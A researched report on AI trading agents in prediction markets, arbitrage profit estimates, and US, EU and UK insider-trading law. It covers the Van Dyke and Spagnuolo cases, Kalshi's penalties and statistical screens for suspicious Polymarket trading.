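*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) compared three trading agents by replaying past Kalshi order books, with fees, for four sets of crypto, weather and sports markets. One agent traded at random, one used a small language model (GPT-4.1 nano), and one followed a conventional rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average. Fees and losing positions could make frequent trading unprofitable, while a rule that took fees into account remained competitive when prices were volatile.

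Some reports are more favorable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays start-up founders' accounts of large profits from AI trading on Kalshi and Polymarket. These accounts may be true, and the founders may have better systems than the ones researchers tested. But founders who made money have more reason to discuss their results than founders who lost it, and those reporting profits are trying to attract customers and investors.

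### Why an accurate forecaster can lose money

Suppose many events each have a true chance of 50%, and the market's midpoint price for each is 50 cents. An agent estimates 45% for half of them and 55% for the other half. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. The market scores 0.25 and the agent 0.2525, so a forecasting contest would rate them almost equally accurate.

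If "Yes" and "No" contracts each cost 51.5 cents, the agent calculates an expected gain of 3.5 cents a contract in every market and buys. But its disagreements with the price are all mistakes, so it loses an average of 1.5 cents a contract, or about 3% of its stake, before fees.

An agent that forecasts worse than the market on most questions can still make money if it identifies the few where it has better information and trades only on those.

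Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, tested how much the rules for choosing and sizing bets matter by applying different rules to past forecasts from an agent trading on Polymarket. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that showed an expected gain | 58 | −10.7% |
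| The same trades, with more money on larger expected gains | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on trades that passed checks on confidence, liquidity and risk | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same 42 trades, with stakes adjusted for expected gain and risk | 42 | +15.9% |

Betting more on larger expected gains did the most damage because some of the largest gaps between forecast and price were the agent's biggest mistakes. The fourth rule filtered the trades before sizing them and started from a quarter of the stake recommended by the Kelly formula, which maximizes long-run growth if the forecasts are correct. With "Yes" at 40 cents and an estimate of 50%, the formula recommends staking a sixth of the trader's money, so the agent would start from about 4%.

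The 15.9% return is weak evidence that the agent can make money. It was a $131 profit on 42 trades, some not yet settled, and the profit formula leaves out fees. The same trades lost money with equal stakes, so the result depends on which few bets happened to be large. The comparison is better evidence that trading rules can matter as much as forecasts. Wang and colleagues also cite *The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025), in which training an agent to predict more accurately could make its trading worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

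### Profit from inconsistent prices

Some traders make money on prediction markets without forecasting anything. They use arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and their "Yes" contracts cost 40, 35 and 20 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 95 cents and will receive $1 whoever wins. The trader only needs to know that one of the three must win.

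The most widely quoted estimate of arbitrage profits on Polymarket is about $40 million, from *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) examined 86 million trading records for markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025, when Polymarket charged no trading fees. About $10.6 million came from "Yes" and "No" prices for the same outcome that did not add up to a dollar, and $29 million from inconsistent prices among the possible outcomes of one event. Separate but logically related markets contributed only about $95,000. The ten most profitable accounts made $8.2 million. Several traded so often that they were probably automated, but the records contain no evidence that they used AI models.

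The $40 million probably includes a lot of profit that was not strictly arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues treated an account's purchases as one arbitrage if they were made within about an hour of each other, and sometimes estimated the cost of outcomes the account had not bought. A trader who bought "Yes" at 40 cents and then, after news moved the price, bought "No" at 45 would count as an arbitrageur. Between the two purchases, that trader held an ordinary bet that could have lost money.

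*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) uses stricter criteria. It counts a profit only if the trader bought every contract in a complete set within ten minutes, or bought contracts and exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds. Under these criteria, profits for the same year were $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier estimate. Profits for all the periods studied totaled $1.12 million.

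Part of the difference is that Gebele and colleagues left out mismatches between "Yes" and "No" on the same outcome. Polymarket's two order books show the same orders, and in a week of data from May 2026 they matched except for 20 isolated glitches in the data feed. But removing that category from the $40 million still leaves $29 million, compared with the strict figure of $291,424. The strict figure will miss some real arbitrage, such as sets that took longer than ten minutes to complete. The true amount probably lies between the two, and $40 million is not a safe estimate of risk-free profit.

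The profits are also shrinking. The median gain from using the conversion tool was about $1 through July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Many price gaps close within seconds, which favors fixed-rule bots over agents that take time to reason before trading.

A language model may be more useful for finding markets that are logically related but described in different words. Saguillo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election. After an automatic check of the model's answers, 374 pairs seemed suitable for arbitrage, but the researchers read them and found that only 13 were. The model often confused related events, such as winning the popular vote and winning the presidency. Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, but an agent that makes one can lose money on a trade it believes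 is guaranteed to profit.

Arbitrage also complicates the search for insiders. An arbitrageur can build a long record of profits without private information, and a follower who copies only one of the arbitrageur's purchases takes on a risk that the arbitrageur offset with another purchase. Jia and Sun's criteria for skilled wallets therefore excluded those that bet on both sides in more than 10% of events.

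## What counts as material nonpublic information in law

US law has no general ban on trading with better information than other people have. A trader who pays for a poll and bets on the result is acting lawfully, while an employee who bets on an employer's secrets may be committing fraud. The difference is mainly how each got the information and whether they deceived anyone by using it. Insider trading law also normally requires the information to be both material and nonpublic (MNPI).

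### When a fact is material

The US Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote, and applied the definition to share trading in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information.

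The CFTC has a similar definition in Regulation 1.59, which restricts people who work for exchanges or sit on their boards and committees. Under this regulation, information is material if, once publicly known, it would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to trade a particular contract. The regulation's examples include other people's positions and trading strategies, and actions an exchange plans to take.

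Private information is often about events that may not happen. In *Basic*, a company had publicly denied merger talks, and the Court held that whether such talks are material depends on the probability of the merger and its size relative to the company. An event contract has a fixed payout, so information matters only to the extent that it changes the probability of the event.

This can make the same fact far more important to a contract than to a share. Suppose Company B's shares are worth $60 with a merger and $50 without one. A fact that raises the chance of a merger from 10% to 40% raises the shares' value from $51 to $54, or about 6%. It raises the value of a "Yes" contract on the merger from 10 cents to 40 cents, or 300%.

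Some facts matter to only one of the two. For example, a contract on whether a company will release a new phone by 30 June might have "Yes" trading at 40 cents.

| Fact known only inside the company | Effect on the shares | Effect on "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The launch has moved from 28 June to 2 July | Almost none | Falls to nearly zero |
| Profit will be 20% above analysts' forecasts | Large rise | Almost none |
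| A safety fault will delay the phone by a year | Large fall | Falls to nearly zero |

A company that lists as sensitive only the facts that could affect its share price would probably leave out the four-day delay, even though the delay determines how the contract resolves.

Facts that only shift the odds are harder to classify, because neither the Supreme Court nor the CFTC has set a numerical threshold for materiality. A fact that raises the chance of an outcome by 20 percentage points is clearly material. But if the gap between buying and selling prices were 3 cents, a reasonable trader would probably ignore a fact that raises the chance by one point, because the gain wouldn't cover the cost of the trade.

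Knowing how an exchange will interpret an ambiguous settlement rule can be as valuable as knowing about the event. Regulation 1.59 bars exchange staff from trading on material nonpublic information they get through special access in their jobs, and from passing it on. The CFTC may apply this regulation to prediction market staff, according to King & Spalding's *New Trick, Same Crime?* (2026).

### When a fact is public

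Under Regulation 1.59, information is nonpublic until somebody releases it in a way that makes it generally available to the trading public. A fact can therefore be public even if almost nobody has noticed it. The flight records in the merger example are public. An agent that combines them with other public facts may reach a conclusion nobody else has, but it has not used nonpublic information. Securities regulators have long let analysts do this under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, even when some of the pieces are nonpublic facts too minor to be material.

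A fact leaked to a few people is still nonpublic, and even an announced fact can remain nonpublic for a time. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a director of a mining company phoned his broker minutes after the company told reporters about a huge ore discovery. A federal appeals court held that he had traded too early, because the news had not yet reached the wider investing public. Insiders have to wait until it does, but a trader with no duty to anyone can act on an announcement as soon as it appears.

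Théo's neighbor poll was nonpublic and almost certainly material. But he had paid for it and owed no one a duty not to use it, so trading on it would not have been insider trading under the US theories. For most private traders, whether a trade counts as insider trading depends on whether they owe such a duty.

### Insiders, outsiders and tips

The law on these duties comes from cases under Rule 10b-5, the anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Congressional Research Service explains the two theories that courts have developed. Under the classical theory, a company's directors, officers and temporary insiders, such as its outside lawyers, owe a duty of trust to its shareholders. Insiders who trade the company's shares on MNPI deceive the people on the other side of the trade.

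*Chiarella v. United States* (1980) showed the limits of this theory. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer that handled takeover documents with the companies' names concealed. He figured out the targets' names and bought their shares. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he had no relationship of trust with the people who sold to him, and silence is fraudulent only if there is a duty to speak.

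The misappropriation theory covers many of the outsiders whom the classical theory misses, because it is based on the duty a trader owes to the source of the information. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer whose firm represented a bidder in a takeover bought shares and options in the target and made more than $4.3 million. The Supreme Court held that he could be guilty of defrauding his firm and its client, because he pretended to be loyal to them while secretly using their information. If a trader tells the source about the plan to trade, the source is not deceived and the theory does not apply, though the trader may still be in breach of contract.

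*Dirks v. SEC* (1983) is the leading case on tips. A person who trades on a tip is liable if the insider breached a duty by giving it for personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. The benefit can be money or the satisfaction of making a gift to a friend or relative. Raymond Dirks, an analyst, had passed on a former insider's evidence of a massive fraud at an insurance company. He was not liable, because the source wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing from the tip.

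Suppose an unpublished poll shows that a contract priced at 40 cents is worth 70 cents. Under these theories, the legal consequences of trading on the poll differ greatly from trader to trader.

| Trader | Duty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Client who commissioned the poll | None | Lawful |
| Polling firm's employee who promised confidentiality | To the employer and the client | Misappropriation |
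| Friend who gets the results from the employee as a gift and knows they are confidential | Derived from the employee's duty | Liable for trading on a tip |
| Stranger who overhears two employees on a train | None | Usually lawful |

There is a precedent for a stranger who trades on overheard information. In 1984 a federal court in Oklahoma cleared the football coach Barry Switzer of insider trading. He had bought shares in a company after overhearing an executive talk about it to his wife at a track meet.

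The classical theory rarely fits derivatives because their traders usually owe each other no duty. When a company director sells shares in the company, the buyers become part-owners of the business the director manages. If the director instead sells a "Yes" contract on the company's next product, the buyer may own no shares. Contracts on inflation or the weather have no issuing company whose managers could owe anyone a duty.

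### Rule 180.1, element by element

Until 2010, US derivatives law restricted insider trading only by employees of the CFTC and of the organizations it registers. Congress then broadened the CFTC's anti-fraud powers in the Dodd-Frank Act, and in 2011 the agency adopted Rule 180.1, modeled on Rule 10b-5. The CFTC says that court decisions on Rule 10b-5 will guide, but not control, how it applies Rule 180.1.

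In one of the CFTC's examples, a video editor for a YouTube channel traded Kalshi contracts about the channel in 2025, apparently knowing what was in its unreleased videos. Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026) reproduces the agency's view that the editor "potentially" broke the rule.

| Element | What the CFTC must prove | The video editor |
|---|---|---|
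| Covered transaction | A swap, a commodity sale in interstate commerce, or a future on a registered exchange | Contracts on the channel, if they are swaps |
| MNPI | Important information that is not generally available | The contents of unreleased videos |
| Deception | Secret use of the information in breach of an existing duty to its source | Betting on the channel's confidential material |
| Scienter | Intent or recklessness | Knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that this was a breach |

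Recklessness here means a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing. The rule also covers attempts, so an unfilled order can be enough to violate it. It applies to swaps traded off registered exchanges too, so the CFTC can bring a case about trades on Polymarket's offshore venue.

Under paragraph (b) of the rule, a trader does not have to reveal nonpublic information to the other side, even if it would affect the price, unless silence would make something the trader has said misleading. Levin, Deegan and colleagues conclude in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (2026) that merely having such information while trading is not fraud. The CFTC took the same position when it adopted the rule, noting that derivatives markets have long let people trade "on the basis of lawfully obtained" MNPI.

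Derivatives markets could hardly work if companies were barred from trading on their own private information. A grain merchant that has just agreed to a large export sale buys wheat futures to protect against rising prices, and it would pay more if it had to announce the sale first. The merchant owns the information, so it deceives nobody by using it. By the same reasoning, a shipping company that plans to send its fleet around Africa could buy a contract that pays out if traffic through the Suez Canal falls.

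The shipping company in that example can also influence the result, which is a second problem. Levin and colleagues call this structural risk, as distinct from the informational risk of misusing a secret. The law on structural risk is unsettled. In another 2025 case, a political candidate traded a Kalshi contract on his own candidacy, and the CFTC again saw a potential violation. It referred to a possible scheme to defraud but did not explain who was deceived. It did not accuse him of misappropriation, which would have been difficult because a candidate's plans are his own. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one commentator has questioned whether existing law supports the fraud theory.

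Kalshi's own rules are clearer and much stricter. They ban trading by anyone who has access to MNPI about a contract's subject, or any influence over the outcome, whether or not the trader has broken a duty. The shipping company could therefore lose its account without having broken federal law.

### The stricter rule for government information

Congress has gone further in restricting trades on nonpublic federal information. Section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act contains the "Eddie Murphy rule", named after the star of *Trading Places* (1983), in which the heroes use a stolen government crop report to make a fortune in orange juice futures. The Dodd-Frank Act created the rule in 2010 for employees and agents of federal agencies, and the STOCK Act extended it in 2012 to members of Congress, judges and their staff.

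According to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026), the prohibition applies if an official learns something through the job that could affect the price of a commodity, future or swap, and trades on it for personal gain before it is generally available. Unlike Rule 180.1, the prohibition does not require prosecutors to prove that the official deceived anyone. The information only has to be capable of affecting the price, which is an easier test to meet than whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. An official also may not pass the information on to help somebody else trade, and the recipient may not knowingly use it. Neither of these bans requires the personal benefit that *Dirks* requires.

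The rule also applies to people outside government who obtain the government's confidential information, according to Sidley's *White Collar Defense and Investigations Update* (2026). But the information must come from the federal government, so a governor's aide who bets on a state budget, or a foreign official who bets on a border closure, would have to be prosecuted on some other legal basis.

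The STOCK Act also made clear that federal officials owe the government and US citizens a duty of trust over MNPI they get through their jobs. Without such a duty, an official charged under the securities laws could have argued that no one was deceived. However, Congress wrote this duty into the securities statute and applied the separate trading ban to derivatives instead.

Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier, is the first person to face charges under the Eddie Murphy rule. He is accused of betting on Polymarket that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, shortly before a raid that he had helped to plan. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026. Van Dyke had signed nondisclosure agreements, and his lawyers wanted to argue that he complied with them because he never revealed the plan. The judge, Margaret Garnett, ruled that complying with those agreements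 is not a defense to insider trading, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

### When confidential information is property

Prosecutors can also use the wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over the phone or internet. It applies to any kind of bet, so they don't have to prove that the contract is a swap. But they do have to prove that the information was the victim's property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that The Wall Street Journal's unpublished columns were its property, because a newspaper makes money from its news. Two recent decisions by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, make this requirement harder to meet.

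*United States v. Blaszczak* (2022) involved leaks from the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program. A consultant learned of planned changes to the agency's payment rates and told hedge fund partners, who traded shares of the companies affected. The court held that the content and timing of the agency's decisions were not its property under the wire fraud and securities fraud statutes, because the agency was acting as a regulator when it set rates and lost no sales from the leak. The court also threw out convictions under Section 641, which prohibits stealing any "thing of value" from the United States. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the court left open whether other confidential government information could qualify.

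In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), the information belonged to a private company. Nathan Chastain worked for OpenSea, an online market for digital collectibles, and bought items he knew the company was about to feature on its website. The Second Circuit overturned his wire fraud conviction because the judge had not told the jury that the information needed to have commercial value to OpenSea. There was evidence that the company had no important commercial interest in keeping its choices secret. In January 2026 prosecutors moved to drop the case for good.

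Event contracts often depend on facts that have no direct commercial value to the organization that holds them. Information about which word a chief executive will use in a speech, for example, may be worth a great deal to traders in a "mention" contract and nothing to the company. Prosecutors can try to show that such information has indirect value. King & Spalding suggests that in cases about basketball players' injuries, the government may have to argue that secrecy protects the integrity of the games and therefore the league's income.

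Van Dyke's lawyers made a related argument in their motion to dismiss, claiming that secret plans for a military raid are not property because they have no connection to commerce. The comparison with *Blaszczak* is serious because the government kept the Maduro plan secret to protect soldiers' lives. Marc Weinstein, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*, said that if the charges are legally unsound, the case reveals a "gaping hole" in criminal law. Judge Garnett refused to dismiss the charges.

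Neither *Blaszczak* nor *Chastain* directly limits the Eddie Murphy rule, which does not require the information to be property. Akin Gump (2026) therefore expects prosecutors to rely on that rule more often. Courts have yet to decide whether the reasoning in the two decisions applies to Rule 180.1.

### Whether event contracts are swaps

The Eddie Murphy rule covers only futures, options and swaps, and most cases under Rule 180.1 would also treat an event contract as a swap. US courts disagree about whether event contracts are swaps. The statutory definition of a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on "an event or contingency associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

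Those words, read literally, cover almost everything. The result of a basketball final affects shirt sales and hotel bookings, so a contract on it would be a swap, and so would an ordinary bet with a bookmaker. The same statute confines most people's swaps to registered exchanges, so state-licensed sportsbooks would be breaking federal law. It is hard to believe that Congress intended this. In October 2026, the CFTC proposed that sports event contracts are swaps and sportsbook wagers are not, according to VitalLaw's *sportsbook wagers are not ‘swaps‘ but sports-related event contracts are* (2026).

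The appellate cases so far are about sports and gambling law. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps and that federal law therefore shields them from state regulation. In a New Jersey case, a Third Circuit majority agreed that sports contracts fit the statutory definition of a swap (Paul Weiss, *A Divided Third Circuit Holds That the CFTC Has Exclusive Jurisdiction*). On 28 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in a Nevada case that Kalshi was unlikely to prove that its sports contracts are swaps (Proskauer, *Hedge or Bet*). The Sixth Circuit had heard a similar case from Ohio, and by November the appeals courts stood two to one against Kalshi (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

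Trial judges are divided too. In October a judge in Chicago found that Kalshi's championship contracts are likely swaps (Tupikova, *Federal Judge Blocks Illinois Licensing of Kalshi's Sports Contracts*, 2026). In November a judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on another platform, Novig, are not swaps (Tupikova, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*, 2026). The Manhattan judge sits in the same court as Judge Garnett, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

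Van Dyke has used the dispute against both the prosecutors and the CFTC, which is suing him separately. In a letter in the civil case, his lawyers wrote, "Such geopolitical bets are not 'swaps'" (quoted in DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*). The CFTC responds that the Maduro contract meets the statutory definition. Prosecutors argue that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic", and so qualify even under the Sixth Circuit's test (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026). Judge Garnett left the question for trial, and the answer could decide three of the five charges.

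The prosecutors have a stronger case than Kalshi does on sport, because a change of government in a major oil producer affects fuel prices, sanctions and debt, whereas a game's economic effects are mostly incidental. If courts settle on a narrow test, contracts on inflation or interest rates will almost certainly pass it, but contracts on the contents of a YouTube video may well fail. The CFTC could then punish an insider in one Kalshi market but not in another.

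The CFTC has a fallback argument that event contracts are options, which the statute also counts as swaps. Some contracts about individual companies might instead fall under the SEC. For contracts that neither agency covers, the government would have to rely on state law and on wire fraud, which has a property requirement.

The Supreme Court may settle the matter. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia have urged it to take New Jersey's case (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). On 7 December Kalshi asked the Court to wait, arguing that the CFTC's recent rulemaking changes the dispute (Gouker, *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*, 2026). The rulemaking may have limited effect because, since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading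 of an ambiguous statute.

### Inside information in the EU and the UK

European law is stricter on traders but covers fewer event contracts. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines inside information as precise, unpublished information about a company or financial instrument that would probably have a significant effect on prices if it became public. A fact that settles a binary contract easily meets the requirement of a significant price effect.

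The EU ban covers anyone who trades on inside information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information, even if they breach no duty. A stranger who overhears a secret on a train can usually trade on it in the United States, but would break the law in the EU if the ban covered the contract. Research based on public data does not in itself count as inside information, so an agent could normally trade lawfully on what it infers from public flight records.

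The regulation applies only to financial instruments that trade on a European venue or whose price is linked to one that does. EU law counts many cash-settled derivatives on inflation, other official statistics and the weather as financial instruments. For these, the information must also be reasonably expected to be published, or the law or market rules must require its disclosure, so an unreleased inflation figure qualifies. A contract on an election or a football match probably is not a financial instrument, so the ban would not protect people who trade it. National gambling law would usually govern it.

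The UK kept its own version of the EU regulation after Brexit, and it can also prosecute people for betting with confidential knowledge. The Gambling Act 2005 makes it a crime to cheat at gambling, with a maximum sentence of two years. The Act gives deception and interference as examples of cheating but does not limit the offense to them, and in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017) the UK Supreme Court held that cheating does not have to be dishonest. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission, which regulates betting in Great Britain, charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. Its investigation had focused on people suspected of knowing the date in advance.

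The Act defines a bet to include a wager on whether almost anything will happen or is true, but it excludes contracts that fall under financial regulation. An event contract in Britain is therefore probably either a bet, to which the cheating offense applies, or a financial contract, which the market abuse rules may cover. A speechwriter who bet on which words a minister would use could be charged with cheating, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the words were property or that the bet was a swap.

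## Known and suspected insider trades by people

US prosecutors brought the first criminal cases over insider trading on prediction markets in 2026, and no jury had reached a verdict in such a case by early December. The most detailed accounts of how insiders trade these markets therefore come from prosecutors, and the defendants dispute the charges.

### Gannon Van Dyke and the Maduro raid

Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the army's special forces, had access from about 8 December 2025 to classified plans for capturing Nicolás Maduro, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and placed about 13 bets between the next day and 2 January. All were "Yes" bets on four similar contracts, including whether US forces would be in Venezuela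 by 31 January and whether Maduro would be out of power by then. US forces seized Maduro in Caracas before dawn on 3 January.

Van Dyke's bets cost about $33,000 and allegedly made a profit of $409,881. On those figures, he paid about 7.5 cents for every dollar he got back, so other traders must have thought the events were very unlikely to happen that soon.

Shortly after the raid, journalists and social media users pointed out unusual trades in the Maduro contracts. Polymarket says it flagged Van Dyke's trading to the US authorities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*. He allegedly withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and sent most of his proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. On 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access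 to his email. Prosecutors also say that he switched his crypto exchange account to an email address that was not in his name, which he had created on 14 December, before his first bet. If so, he may have planned to hide the trades from the start, though he could have created the address for another reason.

The soldier was still easy to find. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts, who studies securities law, says the soldier used a personal email address and calls the case "the exception, not the norm".

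Van Dyke's lawyers have not explicitly conceded that he made the trades, and one of them, Mark Geragos, told the court that "all of this information was out there". The possibility of a US invasion was public, since Polymarket already listed contracts on one. But traders with the same public information had priced these contracts at a few cents, which suggests that the timing was still secret, although the prices can't show what Van Dyke relied on.

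The defense also plans to argue that such trading by soldiers was not widely regarded as illegal or improper, which bears on scienter (knowledge of wrongdoing). Prosecutors want the judge to limit the argument unless Van Dyke can show that he knew of other people's bets when he placed his own, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026).

The Van Dyke trial is the first insider trading trial over a prediction market. Opening arguments were due on 8 December, the day after jury selection (Fisher, 2026, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*). The trial should last less than two weeks and also has to address the swap question (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

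### Michele Spagnuolo and Google's search data

Each December, Google publishes "Year in Search", a ranking of the people and topics whose popularity stood out that year. Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, allegedly looked up the results early and bet on them. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* describes an internal tool with a banner that read "Google Confidential" in red. Spagnuolo had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies. Google told CNN that all employees had access to the tool, according to a report republished by Seattle Medium.

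Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, Spagnuolo's Polymarket account, AlphaRaccoon, allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. One winning bet was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of the year. That is a return of about 44% on the total risked, compared with more than 1,200% for Van Dyke. A trader who knows the answer can profit at high prices as well as low ones, for example by paying 90 cents for "No" on a name that will not win. Investigators who looked only for successful bets on long shots would miss such a trade.

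Before the arrest, *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, March 2026) described how the account's trader had predicted Google's rankings "with uncanny precision" and earned more than $1 million. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) reports that prosecutors unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on 27 May, and that the CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day. Polymarket told Reuters that it had helped law enforcement.

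Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges on 2 September. He is not outright denying that he made money from Google's internal data, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). His lawyers argue that the bets were not swaps and that the United States has no authority over an Italian in Zurich who used a non-US platform. They also argue that the data had no commercial value to Google, an argument that became stronger after the *Chastain* decision. It also helps this argument that Google gives the rankings away once they are ready. But Google's spokesperson called the data "our marketing material", and prosecutors could reply that companies pay for marketing because it has commercial value.

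### Cases in Israel, Britain and an audit firm

Israeli authorities have indicted an army reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified wartime information to profit on Polymarket, according to Mitts and Ofir. Sethi, in *Trading on Violence*, reports that the trades came before strikes on Iran in June. (The article gives the year as 2024, but the strikes took place in 2025.)

An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). An auditor sees a client's results before investors do, and many event contracts depend on whether earnings beat a stated figure. Months earlier, Sethi pointed to "compelling evidence" of insider trading before earnings announcements by several companies with the same auditor. One employee of an audit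 firm could produce that pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show that the KPMG employee placed those bets.

Bettors placed the British election-date bets with ordinary bookmakers. On 22 May 2024, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a general election for 4 July. Three days before the announcement, his parliamentary aide Craig Williams had bet £100 on a July election. Williams has acknowledged the bet and is one of the 15 people the Gambling Commission charged with cheating. A bookmaker sets the odds and bears the loss on such a bet, whereas on a prediction market another trader bears the loss.

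### Kalshi's penalties

On 25 February 2026, Kalshi announced penalties against the YouTube channel's editor and the political candidate whose trades the CFTC later used as examples. Swope and Davidson say in *Prediction Market Surveillance* that no registered US exchange had previously taken such action over an event contract. Kalshi, a private exchange, imposed the penalties under its own rules, and no court has ruled that either trader broke the law.

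| Trader | Profit repaid | Penalty | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube channel's editor | $5,397.58 | $15,000 | 2 years |
| Political candidate | $246.36 | $2,000 | 5 years |

The editor did not cooperate with Kalshi's investigation, and the candidate promoted his trade on social media. The CFTC took no action of its own against either of them because the amounts were small.

Kalshi suspended another candidate, Mark Moran, after he traded contracts tied to his own US Senate campaign. Moran, a lawyer and former reality television contestant, is suing the exchange for $15 million in federal court in Virginia. On 30 November, Kalshi asked the court to dismiss the case, according to *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets* (Curcio, 2026).

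### The $143 million estimate

These cases involve a handful of traders. To find out how common suspicious trading is, Mitts and Ofir screened all Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026, which came to more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They scored each wallet separately for each market it traded, because an insider may know one secret and nothing else. The score combined five signals:

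- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how close it came to the event
- how strongly the trader favored one side.

The screen flagged 210,718 combinations of wallet and market. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above what random trading would produce, and made an estimated $143 million in "anomalous profit".

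Some individual trades are hard to explain as luck. Six new wallets made about $1.2 million on purchases that Mitts and Ofir date to just before the US-Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* cites Mitts and Ofir but dates the purchases to October 2024. One of the wallets, Magamyman, made about $553,000. It placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

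The total is much less certain than these examples. The screen uses profitability as one of its five signals, so it favors bets that won, and this partly explains a high win rate among the flagged bets. Comparing them with random trades is fair only if the random trades went through the same screen.

The screen also doesn't separate insiders from people who did good research. Mitts told Columbia Law School that traders who built detailed models of the 2024 election would count as having nonpublic information. Théo's bets, backed by his private poll, would probably score highly on several of the signals. There were more than four flagged combinations for every wallet in the study, and the average one made only about $680. One secret can lead to several flagged combinations (Van Dyke, for example, allegedly bet on four related contracts), but few people know enough secrets to explain an average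 of more than four per wallet.

Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound", because they counted only purchases and left out positions under $500, and because careful insiders can keep their bets small. The figure may be a lower bound for all unusually well-informed trading, but not necessarily for illegal trading, because some unknown part of it is lawful. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that a profitable bet may have been one side of a hedge and that they cannot rule out coincidence. In the Columbia interview, Mitts describes the method as "just a statistical screen".

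A stricter definition produces a much smaller number. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* describes a separate study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues, who looked for accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded at least $1,000 on that event alone, made at least $1,000, and then stopped trading. Of 1.72 million accounts, 1,950 qualified, with a median profit of about $2,760. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) points out that the two studies' totals are not directly comparable, because one counts accounts and the other counts each market an account traded. Still, the gap shows how much any estimate of insider trading depends on the definition.

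### Orcas, whales and bots

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) covers only long-shot bets, both winning and losing. The collective is a nonprofit research group that wants a ban on markets in military events, so it has a stake in the result. It examined 78,496 bets across all Polymarket markets settled by 5 May 2026. Each bet put at least $2,500, within an hour, on an outcome priced at 35 cents or less. The group then sorted the 12,355 wallets that placed these bets.

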